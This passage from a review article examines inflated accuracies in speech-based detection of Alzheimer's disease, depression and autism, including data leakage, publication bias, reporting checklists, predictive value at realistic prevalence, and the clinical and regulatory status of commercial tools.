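Leakage also made the audio model itself worse. When the validation data included speakers from the training data, R² on the test set fell from −0.058 to −0.250, although the test participants were new in both versions. The researchers stopped training once the validation error no longer improved. With familiar speakers in the validation set, the error kept falling as the model memorised them, so training went on too long.

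Danylenko and Unold conclude that, without leakage, their models consistently did worse than predicting the mean. This holds for the mean of the test participants, which nobody would know in advance. Compared with predicting the mean of the training participants, the audio model did slightly better on the test set, with an average error of 5.00 points against 5.15, but the model that used both audio and text had a lower R² (−0.147 against −0.100).

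The experiment is weak evidence about what speech can reveal. The researchers gave each 10- to 30-second utterance the score of the whole interview, although many utterances may contain no sign of depression. They suggest that a model should predict severity from the whole interview.

### Why accuracy should not fall as samples grow

Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022), in *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, combined three systematic reviews of speech and dementia, which together covered 77 studies. They fitted a regression line to 59 classifiers that separated healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease or another cognitive impairment:

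accuracy = 1.02 − 0.04 × log(sample size) − 0.09 × (1 if the patients have an impairment other than Alzheimer's, otherwise 0).

The paper does not specify the base of the logarithm. If it is natural, the line predicts an accuracy of 86% for an Alzheimer's study with 50 samples and 77% for one with 500.

Reported accuracy falls as the amount of training data grows, although more data should leave accuracy unchanged or improve it. Berisha and colleagues attribute this trend to overfitting and selective publication, both of which inflate reported accuracy more in small studies than in large ones.

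Overfitting here includes selecting features on the whole corpus and trying many models on one test set. In theory, using a test set of n cases t times inflates measured performance roughly in proportion to √(t/n).

Selective publication can produce the same trend even if every team follows good practice, because scores vary more on small test sets. *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (2021), an earlier article from the same group, describes an experiment on detecting depression from brain scans. Accuracies ranged from 51% to 79% on test sets of 100 people, and from 35% to 95% on sets of 20.

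If every model had a true accuracy of 75% and teams published only results of 80% or more, about 41% of teams with 20 test cases would reach that mark by luck, and their published average would be 84%. With 200 test cases, about 6% would reach it, with an average of 81%. Published accuracy would therefore fall as samples grew, even though all the models were equally accurate.

The trend has other possible explanations. Larger studies may include milder cases or several clinics, which makes the task harder. Berisha and colleagues also took the best model from each paper, and the best of several scores is more inflated when the sample is small. Their selection rule may explain part of the trend.

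*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) found a similar but weak trend across 209 results, with a rank correlation of −0.22. It cautions that sample size varies with the type of data, the validation method and the difficulty of the task. The trend survived adjustment for several of these factors, but the full model explained only 13% of the variation in accuracy. Performance fell in eight of the ten reviewed studies that allowed a comparison with external data, which is a more direct sign of inflation.

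Vabalas and colleagues found that reported accuracy also fell as sample size increased across 55 autism studies, which were not limited to speech. This kind of analysis would reveal little about depression, because so many papers use the same 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews.

### Estimating the accuracy behind the published scores

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to remove both kinds of inflation. They modelled the average published accuracy at sample size n as

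A + αn^β + ζ/√n + σₙψ(n).

A is the accuracy the field would approach with unlimited data. The second term is negative and shrinks toward zero as n grows, because models trained on little data are less accurate. The third term is the inflation from overfitting. The fourth is the inflation from leaving low results unpublished, which depends on σₙ, the spread of scores at sample size n, and on how strict the cutoff for publication is.

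They then looked for the values that best matched the published averages and spreads. The estimated limit A for speech was 79% for Alzheimer's disease (95% interval 75% to 83%) and 76% for other cognitive impairment (71% to 86%). The estimate for autism, based on several kinds of data, was 72% (65% to 77%).

These limits are rough. Saidi and colleagues could compare three of their brain-scan estimates with later, larger studies, and two of the later results fell within the estimated interval. For autism, the estimate was 87% (80% to 93%), but a study with a sample of 1,026 reached 75%. They had no such check for speech. The method also assumes that one learning curve describes a whole field. The speech papers came from reviews published in 2020 and 2021, so newer foundation models could exceed these limits.

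### Average scores for depression and autism

Sha and colleagues re-examined 25 depression studies from an earlier systematic review, 20 of which used DAIC-WOZ. The table gives simple averages of the scores they list, alongside those from the 2024 autism meta-analysis. *Can Natural Speech Prosody Distinguish Autism Spectrum Disorders?*, the meta-analysis, includes 18 machine-learning studies from 13 papers.

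| Condition | Results | Accuracy | Range of accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 25 | 81% | 54–99% | 76% | 80% |
| Autism | 18 | 78% | 57–98% | 76% | 80% |

A single average for Alzheimer's disease would hide the fact that reported accuracy falls as sample size grows. Based on the trend line from Berisha and colleagues, a review of small studies would report a much higher average accuracy than a review of large ones.

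Sha and colleagues judged that 12 of the 25 depression studies had leakage or a high risk of it. Some of their evidence is direct, such as published code that puts the same speakers in both the training and evaluation sets, but they flagged two studies on the weak evidence that the training and validation curves matched "suspiciously". Danylenko and Unold, whose review also covered text and video, confirmed leakage in a much smaller share of papers but could not rule it out in another quarter of them.

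The flagged studies average 82% accuracy, compared with 80% for the rest, so removing them would barely change the overall average. This small difference does not show that leakage is harmless, because the studies also differ in their models and data. Sha and colleagues also found "no evidence" of leakage in the rest, which does not prove that those studies were sound.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model performs much worse on people with a condition than on people without it. One of the 25 models was 78% accurate but identified only 14% of the depressed people. Only one study repeated its training with different random seeds.

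Sha and colleagues then tested three standard classifiers, using eleven acoustic measurements, on the US voice collection from their leakage experiment. The classifiers did little better than guessing, with an average sensitivity plus specificity of 1.01 to 1.08, where 1 is chance. The most accurate was right 78% of the time, whereas labelling everyone as not depressed would have been right 87% of the time. The result is evidence against those measurements, but Sha and colleagues did not test speech foundation models.

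The autism average of 77.96% is the unweighted mean of 18 accuracies, so a result from 18 people counts as much as one from 183. Weighting by sample size would lower it only to about 77%. The average also counts some people more than once, which is a bigger problem. Three of the 18 results come from one group of 158 people, and two come from Lau and colleagues' English and Cantonese speakers. Those two results are from separate models, one using rhythm (83.5% accuracy) and the other intonation (56.6%), so their average doesn't reflect the accuracy of either.

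The meta-analysis reports heterogeneity for individual speech features but not for the machine-learning results. The usual measure is I², the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. It was 65.6% for average pitch and 73.1% for pitch variability. For the machine-learning results, a rough calculation from the 18 accuracies and sample sizes gives about 80%, assuming the results are independent. Most of the differences between the accuracies therefore reflect differences between the studies, such as the speakers' age, the task or the testing method.

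### What a pooled score can mean

An ordinary meta-analysis of a diagnostic test pools results from much the same test on different groups of patients, so it estimates how well that test works on average. In this field, almost every paper has its own model, and the scores measure different things. A score may come from new speakers, from new segments of speech by speakers the model was trained on, or from the validation set used to choose the model. An average of these scores summarises the published results, but it doesn't estimate how often any model would be right about a new patient.

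Sensitivity and specificity are better suited to pooling than accuracy, which depends on the share of patients in the sample. This holds only if researchers fixed each study's threshold before seeing the test data.

Pooling also exaggerates certainty when studies share test speakers. If k studies each have a standard error s and the correlation between their errors is r, the standard error of their average is

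s × √(r + (1 − r)/k).

Suppose that 20 teams test on the same 35 DAIC-WOZ interviews and each has an accuracy of about 80%. If their results are treated as independent, the average accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the correlation between their results (r) is 0.5, the margin is almost 10 points, and more papers on those interviews could not lower it much.

A more useful meta-analysis would include only tests on speakers who were not in the training data, recover the numbers of true and false positives and negatives from each test, and use one result per group of people. It would also report the range of accuracy to expect in a new setting, so that a clinic could see how far its own accuracy might fall below the average.

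Cross-corpus results are the most relevant to that question, but reviewers have few of them. The 18 autism results include two from Rybner and colleagues, with accuracies of 89% and 68%, but not that team's much poorer results across languages. Huang and colleagues found 83 studies that tried to adapt models to new data for Alzheimer's detection or related tasks, and 14 of those studies used speech or text. Most of the 83 dealt with technical changes such as different equipment. Fewer tested a change of clinic, and few looked at changes in population, diagnosis or time. One reviewer selected the studies and did not record how many were removed at each step, so others cannot fully check the selection.

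Performance can drop sharply even between studies by the same team. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* reports a model with an AUC of 0.63 across two clinical sites, compared with 0.93 in the team's earlier study at one site.

### What the checklists would catch

*Revealing Confounding Biases* (Goria, Polle and colleagues, 2024) lists overfitting, publication bias and the lack of standard procedures for testing and reporting among the possible causes of inflated scores. Three recent checklists address this last problem. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what authors should report about a clinical prediction model, and STARD-AI (2025) does the same for studies of diagnostic accuracy. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge whether a prediction study is likely to be biased.

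None of the three was designed specifically for speech. The table gives a judgement of how each would deal with the faults found in this field.

| Fault | TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missing details of training or partition | Catch | Catches, as a reason for doubt |
| Score from data used to tune the model | Make it visible | Should catch |
| Same speaker in training and test sets | Catch only if authors say what they divided | Should catch if the paper gives the details |
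| Too few patients in the test set | Make it visible | Should catch |
| A single training run | Probably miss | Probably misses |
| Different recording conditions for patients and controls | Make it visible if authors know | Should catch if the paper gives the details |
| Interviewer's questions that reveal the label | Probably miss | Catches only if the assessor knows the corpus |
| Two corpora with the same speakers | Probably miss | Probably misses |
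| Unpublished poor results | Miss | Misses |

The reporting checklists would help most with the 61 papers that Danylenko and Unold could not reconstruct, though a fully reported study can still be wrong. An author who writes "we split the data 80:20" does not say whether the split was by speaker or by segment. Journals that publish speech studies could make this clear by requiring authors to report how many speakers are in each set and how many appear in more than one.

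A confidence interval based on the test speakers leaves out the variation from retraining, so asking for one does not fully solve the problem of single runs. Danylenko and Unold are more specific, recommending that researchers repeat the experiment, report the variation between runs, and state whether the input includes the interviewer.

A PROBAST+AI assessment depends on what the assessor knows as well as what the paper reports. Assessors must judge whether researchers measured the predictors in the same way for everyone, which should lead them to consider the background noise in Pitt. An assessor who did not know that a person had chosen Ellie's follow-up questions would have no reason to suspect a problem with the DAIC-WOZ transcripts.

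Reviewers also have to choose a suitable tool for assessing risk of bias. The 2024 autism meta-analysis used RoB 2, which is meant for randomised trials. It has questions on topics including random assignment and departures from the planned treatment, but none on whether a child's voice was in both the training and test sets.

Checklists for single papers cannot detect selective publication, because the missing results were never published. Registering studies before they begin would help, as would challenges that publish every team's score. Checklists also cannot show that a table labelled "test" contains validation scores, which appears to be the case for FEND's DAIC-WOZ results.

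## Tests on the people a tool would screen

Most scores that reviewers have collected come from corpora whose creators recruited patients and controls separately. A clinic that screens for dementia or depression sees a different mix of people, so a model can be much less useful there even with the same error rates.

### Clear cases and healthy controls

In a typical Alzheimer's corpus, the patients already have a diagnosis and the controls are healthy. For example, Caro, Pérez and colleagues (2026) compared 33 patients with 33 healthy people in *Benchmarking speech biomarkers of Alzheimer's against cognitive and neural measures* and obtained an AUC of 0.84 from speech. In practice, a tool would also screen people with slight memory loss, other kinds of dementia, or slow speech caused by Parkinson's disease or depression.

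The patients in a corpus can also be more severely ill than those in a clinic. In *Speech‐based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials*, König, Tröger and colleagues (2026) studied 415 Swedish patients who had gone to a primary care doctor with cognitive symptoms. Those with dementia averaged 23.1 on the Mini-Mental State Examination and those with MCI averaged 25.6, while the patients in the ADReSS training set averaged 17.

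Suppose risk scores follow a bell curve in each group, and clear cases average two standard deviations above healthy people. A threshold halfway between the two averages gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 84% each. If mild cases average only one standard deviation above healthy people, the same threshold detects half of them. It also wrongly flags half of the people whose scores are just as high because of another illness. In a clinic where three-quarters of people with the condition are mild cases and a fifth of people without it have such an illness, sensitivity falls to 59% and specificity to 77%.

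The other conditions people have also affect how well real models perform. In *Depression and Anxiety Prediction Using Deep Language Models and Transfer Learning*, Rutowski, Lu and colleagues (2024) reported AUCs from 0.79 to 0.86 for models developed at Ellipsis Health. The models did best on people who had both depression and anxiety, or neither. Testing such a model on a corpus that left out people with only one of the two would make it look better than it is.

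### What a positive result means

The positive predictive value (PPV) is another name for precision, the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, p, which is the share of people tested who have the condition:

PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

The table shows what happens when 1,000 people take a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

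| Prevalence | People with the condition flagged | Other people flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 31% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 17% |

Many corpora resemble the first row, while screening populations are closer to the other two. At 10% prevalence, 97% of people who test negative do not have the condition, compared with 90% of everyone tested. If sensitivity and specificity also fell to 59% and 77%, as in the clinic described above, the PPV at this prevalence would be 22%.

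### A depression model moved to older patients

*Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues, 2024) tested an Ellipsis Health text model on 687 sessions with 161 patients from a retirement community in Southern California. The model had been trained on 12,872 sessions with app users whose average age was about 30, and it was not retrained before the test. Both groups answered spoken questions in an app and then completed the PHQ-8, with 10 points as the cutoff for depression.

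The AUC was 0.83 for new speakers from the younger population and 0.76 for the older patients. Among those over 65, it was 0.69. Forty-two of the older patients scored above the cutoff in some sessions and below it in others, and the AUC was 0.61 for them and 0.82 for the rest. Rutowski and colleagues take the 0.82 as a sign that the model transfers well, but 0.76 is more relevant because a clinic cannot tell from one visit whose score will stay on the same side of the cutoff.

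Most of these patients probably had a known history of depression. Lin, Nazreen and colleagues (2022) report in *Feasibility of a Machine Learning-Based Smartphone Application in Detecting Depression and Anxiety* that they studied the same population. Staff found patients through health records and invited them by phone. Of the 263 participants, 240 had a record of depression from the previous two years. The study excluded people with Parkinson's disease, severe cognitive deficits, psychosis, or speech problems from a recent stroke or head injury.

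A test on this group mainly shows whether a model can separate people with current symptoms from people who have recovered. That may be harder than separating severely depressed patients from healthy volunteers, but the test does not show whether the model can detect unrecognised depression.

Lin and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.82 with a newer model. At a sensitivity and specificity of about 75%, the PPV was 54%, which implies that about 28% of the people tested were depressed. At 10% prevalence, the PPV would be 25%. The published 95% interval for the AUC, 0.80 to 0.85, seems too narrow. One recording from each of 263 people would give roughly 0.76 to 0.88. The published interval is closer to what all 1,308 recordings would give if each came from a different person.

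Neither study tested a threshold fixed in advance. Both teams used the test data to find the point where sensitivity and specificity are equal, and reported results near it. Ellipsis Health employed every author on both papers and was the only funder of Lin and colleagues' study.

### The evaluation of Kintsugi's voice tool

Kintsugi, a Californian company, developed a tool that analyses how people speak but not what they say. For *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Participants used their own devices to answer the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds, and completed the PHQ-9. Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 64,058 did not meet the entry criteria and 6,574 had unusable audio. The researchers trained the model on 10,442 of the remaining people and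 evaluated it on the other 4,456.

Sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5%, measured against a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. These figures cover only the 3,536 people the tool classified. For the other 920, about one in five, it recommended further evaluation. If depression was as common in that group as in the rest, the tool identified about 57% of the depressed people in the evaluation set.

The positive predictive value (PPV) was 69% among people who received a verdict, about 46% of whom were depressed. Mazur and colleagues put the US prevalence of major depressive episodes at 8.6%. At that prevalence, the PPV would be 20%.

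The tool found 74% of depressed women but 59% of depressed men. Its specificity was 69% for women and 84% for men. Sensitivity and specificity add up to about 143% for both sexes, so the tool may distinguish depressed from non-depressed people equally well in men and women but flag women more readily. Separate thresholds for men and women could reduce the difference.

The researchers chose two thresholds to limit both false positives and false negatives, but it is unclear from the article whether they chose them before seeing the evaluation results. Kintsugi received a US National Science Foundation grant for the study, and three of the five authors were Kintsugi employees who owned shares in the company.

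### Cognitive impairment in primary care

Colonel, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment*, came closest to testing the patients a clinic would actually screen. They recorded routine doctor's visits by 787 patients in New York and 179 in Chicago. All were at least 55 and had no recorded diagnosis of dementia or MCI. Patients were labelled as impaired if they scored low for their age and education on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point test. By this standard, 21% of the New York patients were impaired. The sample was still selective, because 60% of the people staff reached by phone declined to take part.

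A classifier trained on the New York recordings had an AUC of about 0.73 in both cities, but its errors changed.

| Audio | New York, sensitivity | New York, specificity | Chicago, sensitivity | Chicago, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 82.1% | 52.4% | 51.7% | 72.6% |
| Noise reduced | 83.4% | 44.4% | 68.2% | 63.6% |
| Patient's voice isolated | 83.9% | 50.6% | 49.4% | 73.6% |

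Colonel and colleagues' main result is a sensitivity of 68.2% and a specificity of 63.6% in Chicago, using noise reduction, the audio processing that did best there. In New York, unprocessed audio had the highest AUC by a small margin. If they had chosen the processing by its AUC in New York, the sensitivity in Chicago would have been 51.7%.

They describe their thresholds as predefined, and they aimed for a PPV of about 30%. The PPV in Chicago was exactly 30.4% for all three kinds of audio, so they may have used the Chicago results to set the thresholds. Judging by the published rates, only about 34 of the Chicago patients were impaired, which would make the 95% interval for a sensitivity of 68% about 51% to 81%, much wider than the published 62% to 75%. The authors work at academic medical centres, not for a company selling the test.

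König and colleagues evaluated a commercial test from ki:elements, a German company that employs four of them. Participants learn a list of words and name as many animals as they can in a minute, and software calculates a score from 70 features of their speech. The AUC for separating people with MCI or dementia from people without either was 0.82 for 415 Swedish patients and 0.70 for 159 people in two German cohorts. The Swedish patients took the test in a clinic with staff support, while the German participants took it by phone.

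The people in the Swedish group had sought help for cognitive symptoms, and 68% had MCI or dementia, so they were not a screening population. The study also excluded people whose symptoms the doctor attributed to depression, psychosis or substance abuse, and people who refused referral to a memory clinic.

König and colleagues tested fixed cutoffs for predicting biological signs of Alzheimer's disease in people without dementia. A cutoff chosen in Scottish and Spanish cohorts identified 77% of the Swedish patients with abnormal levels of the protein tau, with a specificity of 70%. This is a rare example of a threshold that still worked in another country and language, although the team had first adjusted the scores within each language. They do not report sensitivity and specificity for cognitive impairment.

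### No equivalent for autism

No comparable study has tested speech alone as a screening tool for autism. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis* notes that there is still little research on voice samples, and that some autistic children start speaking late or have impaired speech.

The large study closest to such a test is *Multimodal AI for risk stratification in autism spectrum disorder* (2025) by Bae, Hong and colleagues, which used data from 1,242 children aged 18 to 48 months. An app recorded the children interacting with their parents. The audio and two screening questionnaires together separated typically developing children from autistic and high-risk children with an AUC of 0.94. This figure does not show how much the audio added, because the questionnaires already screen for autism. A South Korean public research programme supported the work,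 according to The Asia Business Daily.

A test of a camera-based app better illustrates what a prospective study of a speech tool could look like. HealthDay's *App Can Accurately Detect Autism in Young Children* (2023) describes the test, which included 475 children aged 17 to 36 months at several clinics. The study, *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping*, reports a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 80.8%, but a PPV of 40.6%, so most of the children the app flagged were not autistic.

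The company Psyrin is enrolling people in a study of speech in autism, depression and six other conditions, according to Tundra Space's *Mental Health, Intellectual and Neurodevelopmental Disorder Detection With Artificial Intelligence Models*. If participants with different diagnoses complete the same tasks, the study could show whether a model can distinguish autistic people from people with other conditions or only from healthy people.

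### Field results and corpus scores

The table compares the studies that report sensitivity and specificity. The last column applies those figures to a population with 10% prevalence.

| Study | People tested | Reference label | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutowski and colleagues | 161 older patients | PHQ-8 | 70–71% | 69–71% | 20–21% |
| Lin and colleagues | 263 mostly older patients | PHQ-8 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
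| Mazur and colleagues | 3,536 social media recruits | PHQ-9 | 71% | 74% | 23% |
| Colonel and colleagues | 179 primary care patients | Montreal Cognitive Assessment | 68% | 64% | 17% |

These depression results are slightly below the average for the 25 studies that Sha and colleagues re-examined (76% sensitivity and 80% specificity), but much better than Polak and colleagues' results on held-out corpora, where AUC was below 0.5. The companies' larger training sets probably help, but their training and test data were also more alike. Ellipsis Health used similar apps and questions with both populations, Kintsugi recruited its training and test speakers in the same way, and neither company changed the language between training and testing.

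The gap is wider for cognitive impairment. The best ADReSS entry classified 90% of a balanced test set correctly, while Colonel and colleagues' main result corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 66%. Inflated corpus scores may explain only part of this difference, because detecting undiagnosed impairment in an ordinary conversation is harder than detecting diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in a picture description.

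Large private datasets can give precise estimates. *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models* found that stable results required 1,000 responses, and the evaluation set for Kintsugi's tool is well above that. The margin of error for the tool's sensitivity is about two percentage points, small enough to show a real difference between men and women. *Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening* (Lu, Harati and colleagues, 2024) also used a large dataset, from 11,000 Ellipsis Health users, to compare results across kinds of speakers and sessions.

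More recordings do not correct errors in the reference labels. If Kintsugi's tool detects nothing about depression beyond the PHQ-9 result, its sensitivity against a clinical interview would be about 65% and its specificity about 67%. The PHQ-9's own sensitivity and specificity against an interview are both 85%.

Private data also prevent outsiders from checking for duplicate speakers, shortcuts or mistakes in the analysis. Lin and colleagues describe many of their datasets as proprietary, and ki:elements does not disclose its full scoring method. None of these studies tested whether screening helped patients, which would require following people who were offered the test and people who were not.

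### Where the tools stand in late 2026

No speech test for Alzheimer's disease, depression or autism appears to have clearance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. The agency authorised 295 AI devices in 2025, according to *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, so a little-publicised exception is possible.

The best-documented attempt was by Kintsugi, which sought De Novo clearance from the FDA, a route for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a slide presentation on the FDA's website, lists four meetings with the agency between 2022 and 2025. They covered the choice of reference diagnosis, the trial design, the minimum sensitivity and specificity, and studies of clinical usefulness, precision and how people use the tool.

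The resulting trial was to compare the tool with a structured clinical interview, the SCID-5, in up to 1,000 US adults. According to a copy of the registration on Syfrah (2025), a trial directory, the target set in advance was a lower bound of at least 70% for both sensitivity and specificity. The trial excluded people with a history of stroke, dementia or traumatic brain injury, people with voice disorders that affected their speech, and heavy smokers. The main analysis counted only people who had a high-confidence diagnosis and for whom the tool gave a result. This would make the tool look more accurate than it would be in a clinic, where doctors also see borderline cases.

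One of Kintsugi's slides mentions lower bounds of 75% for both measures, but the wording is conditional and the figures may not be trial results. The same slide gives an indeterminate rate of 35%, higher than in Mazur and colleagues' study. It also lists a kappa of 0.28 for the SCID-5 interview, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If this figure describes agreement between clinicians, the interview is an unreliable reference.

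Kintsugi announced on February 11, 2026 that it was closing its commercial business because it could not get clearance in time, according to AI Directory (2026). Innolitics puts the company's regulatory costs at $16 million and states that Kintsugi never filed its application, although the slides refer to a "De Novo submission". There is no sign that the FDA evaluated and rejected the tool.

Innolitics also describes how companies sell health software without clearance. They market it as a general wellness product, use an exemption for software that supports clinical decisions, or add a disclaimer that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (Bornstein and Lopez, 2026) reports that the FDA updated its guidance on wellness products and decision support in January 2026. Kintsugi had at least one customer before it had clearance. Its slides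 report a 19-fold return on investment from the tool at Dreavita, a behavioural health platform, but give no error rates from its use there.

Chu (2025), in *Acryl raises $28M IPO, aiming to bridge medical divide with AI*, reports that South Korea's regulator approved the depression software Acryl-D01 in December 2024. The software estimates the probability of depression from patient interviews and medical records, so the approval does not show that speech alone is sufficient.

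Other tools are still used mainly in research. Drug developers use the ki:elements test to pre-screen volunteers for Alzheimer's trials, but König and colleagues caution that their results do not support using its risk predictions in clinics. *Evaluating an AI-Enabled Mobile Mental Health Monitoring Tool Among Family Caregivers* describes a planned feasibility trial of an Ellipsis Health tool with relatives of cancer patients.

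Outsiders may now be able to test Kintsugi's model. In *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*, Chang announced that the company would release its technology and research publicly. Kintsugi described the tool as "language-agnostic", and researchers could check this on Androids, an Italian corpus labelled with clinicians' diagnoses.
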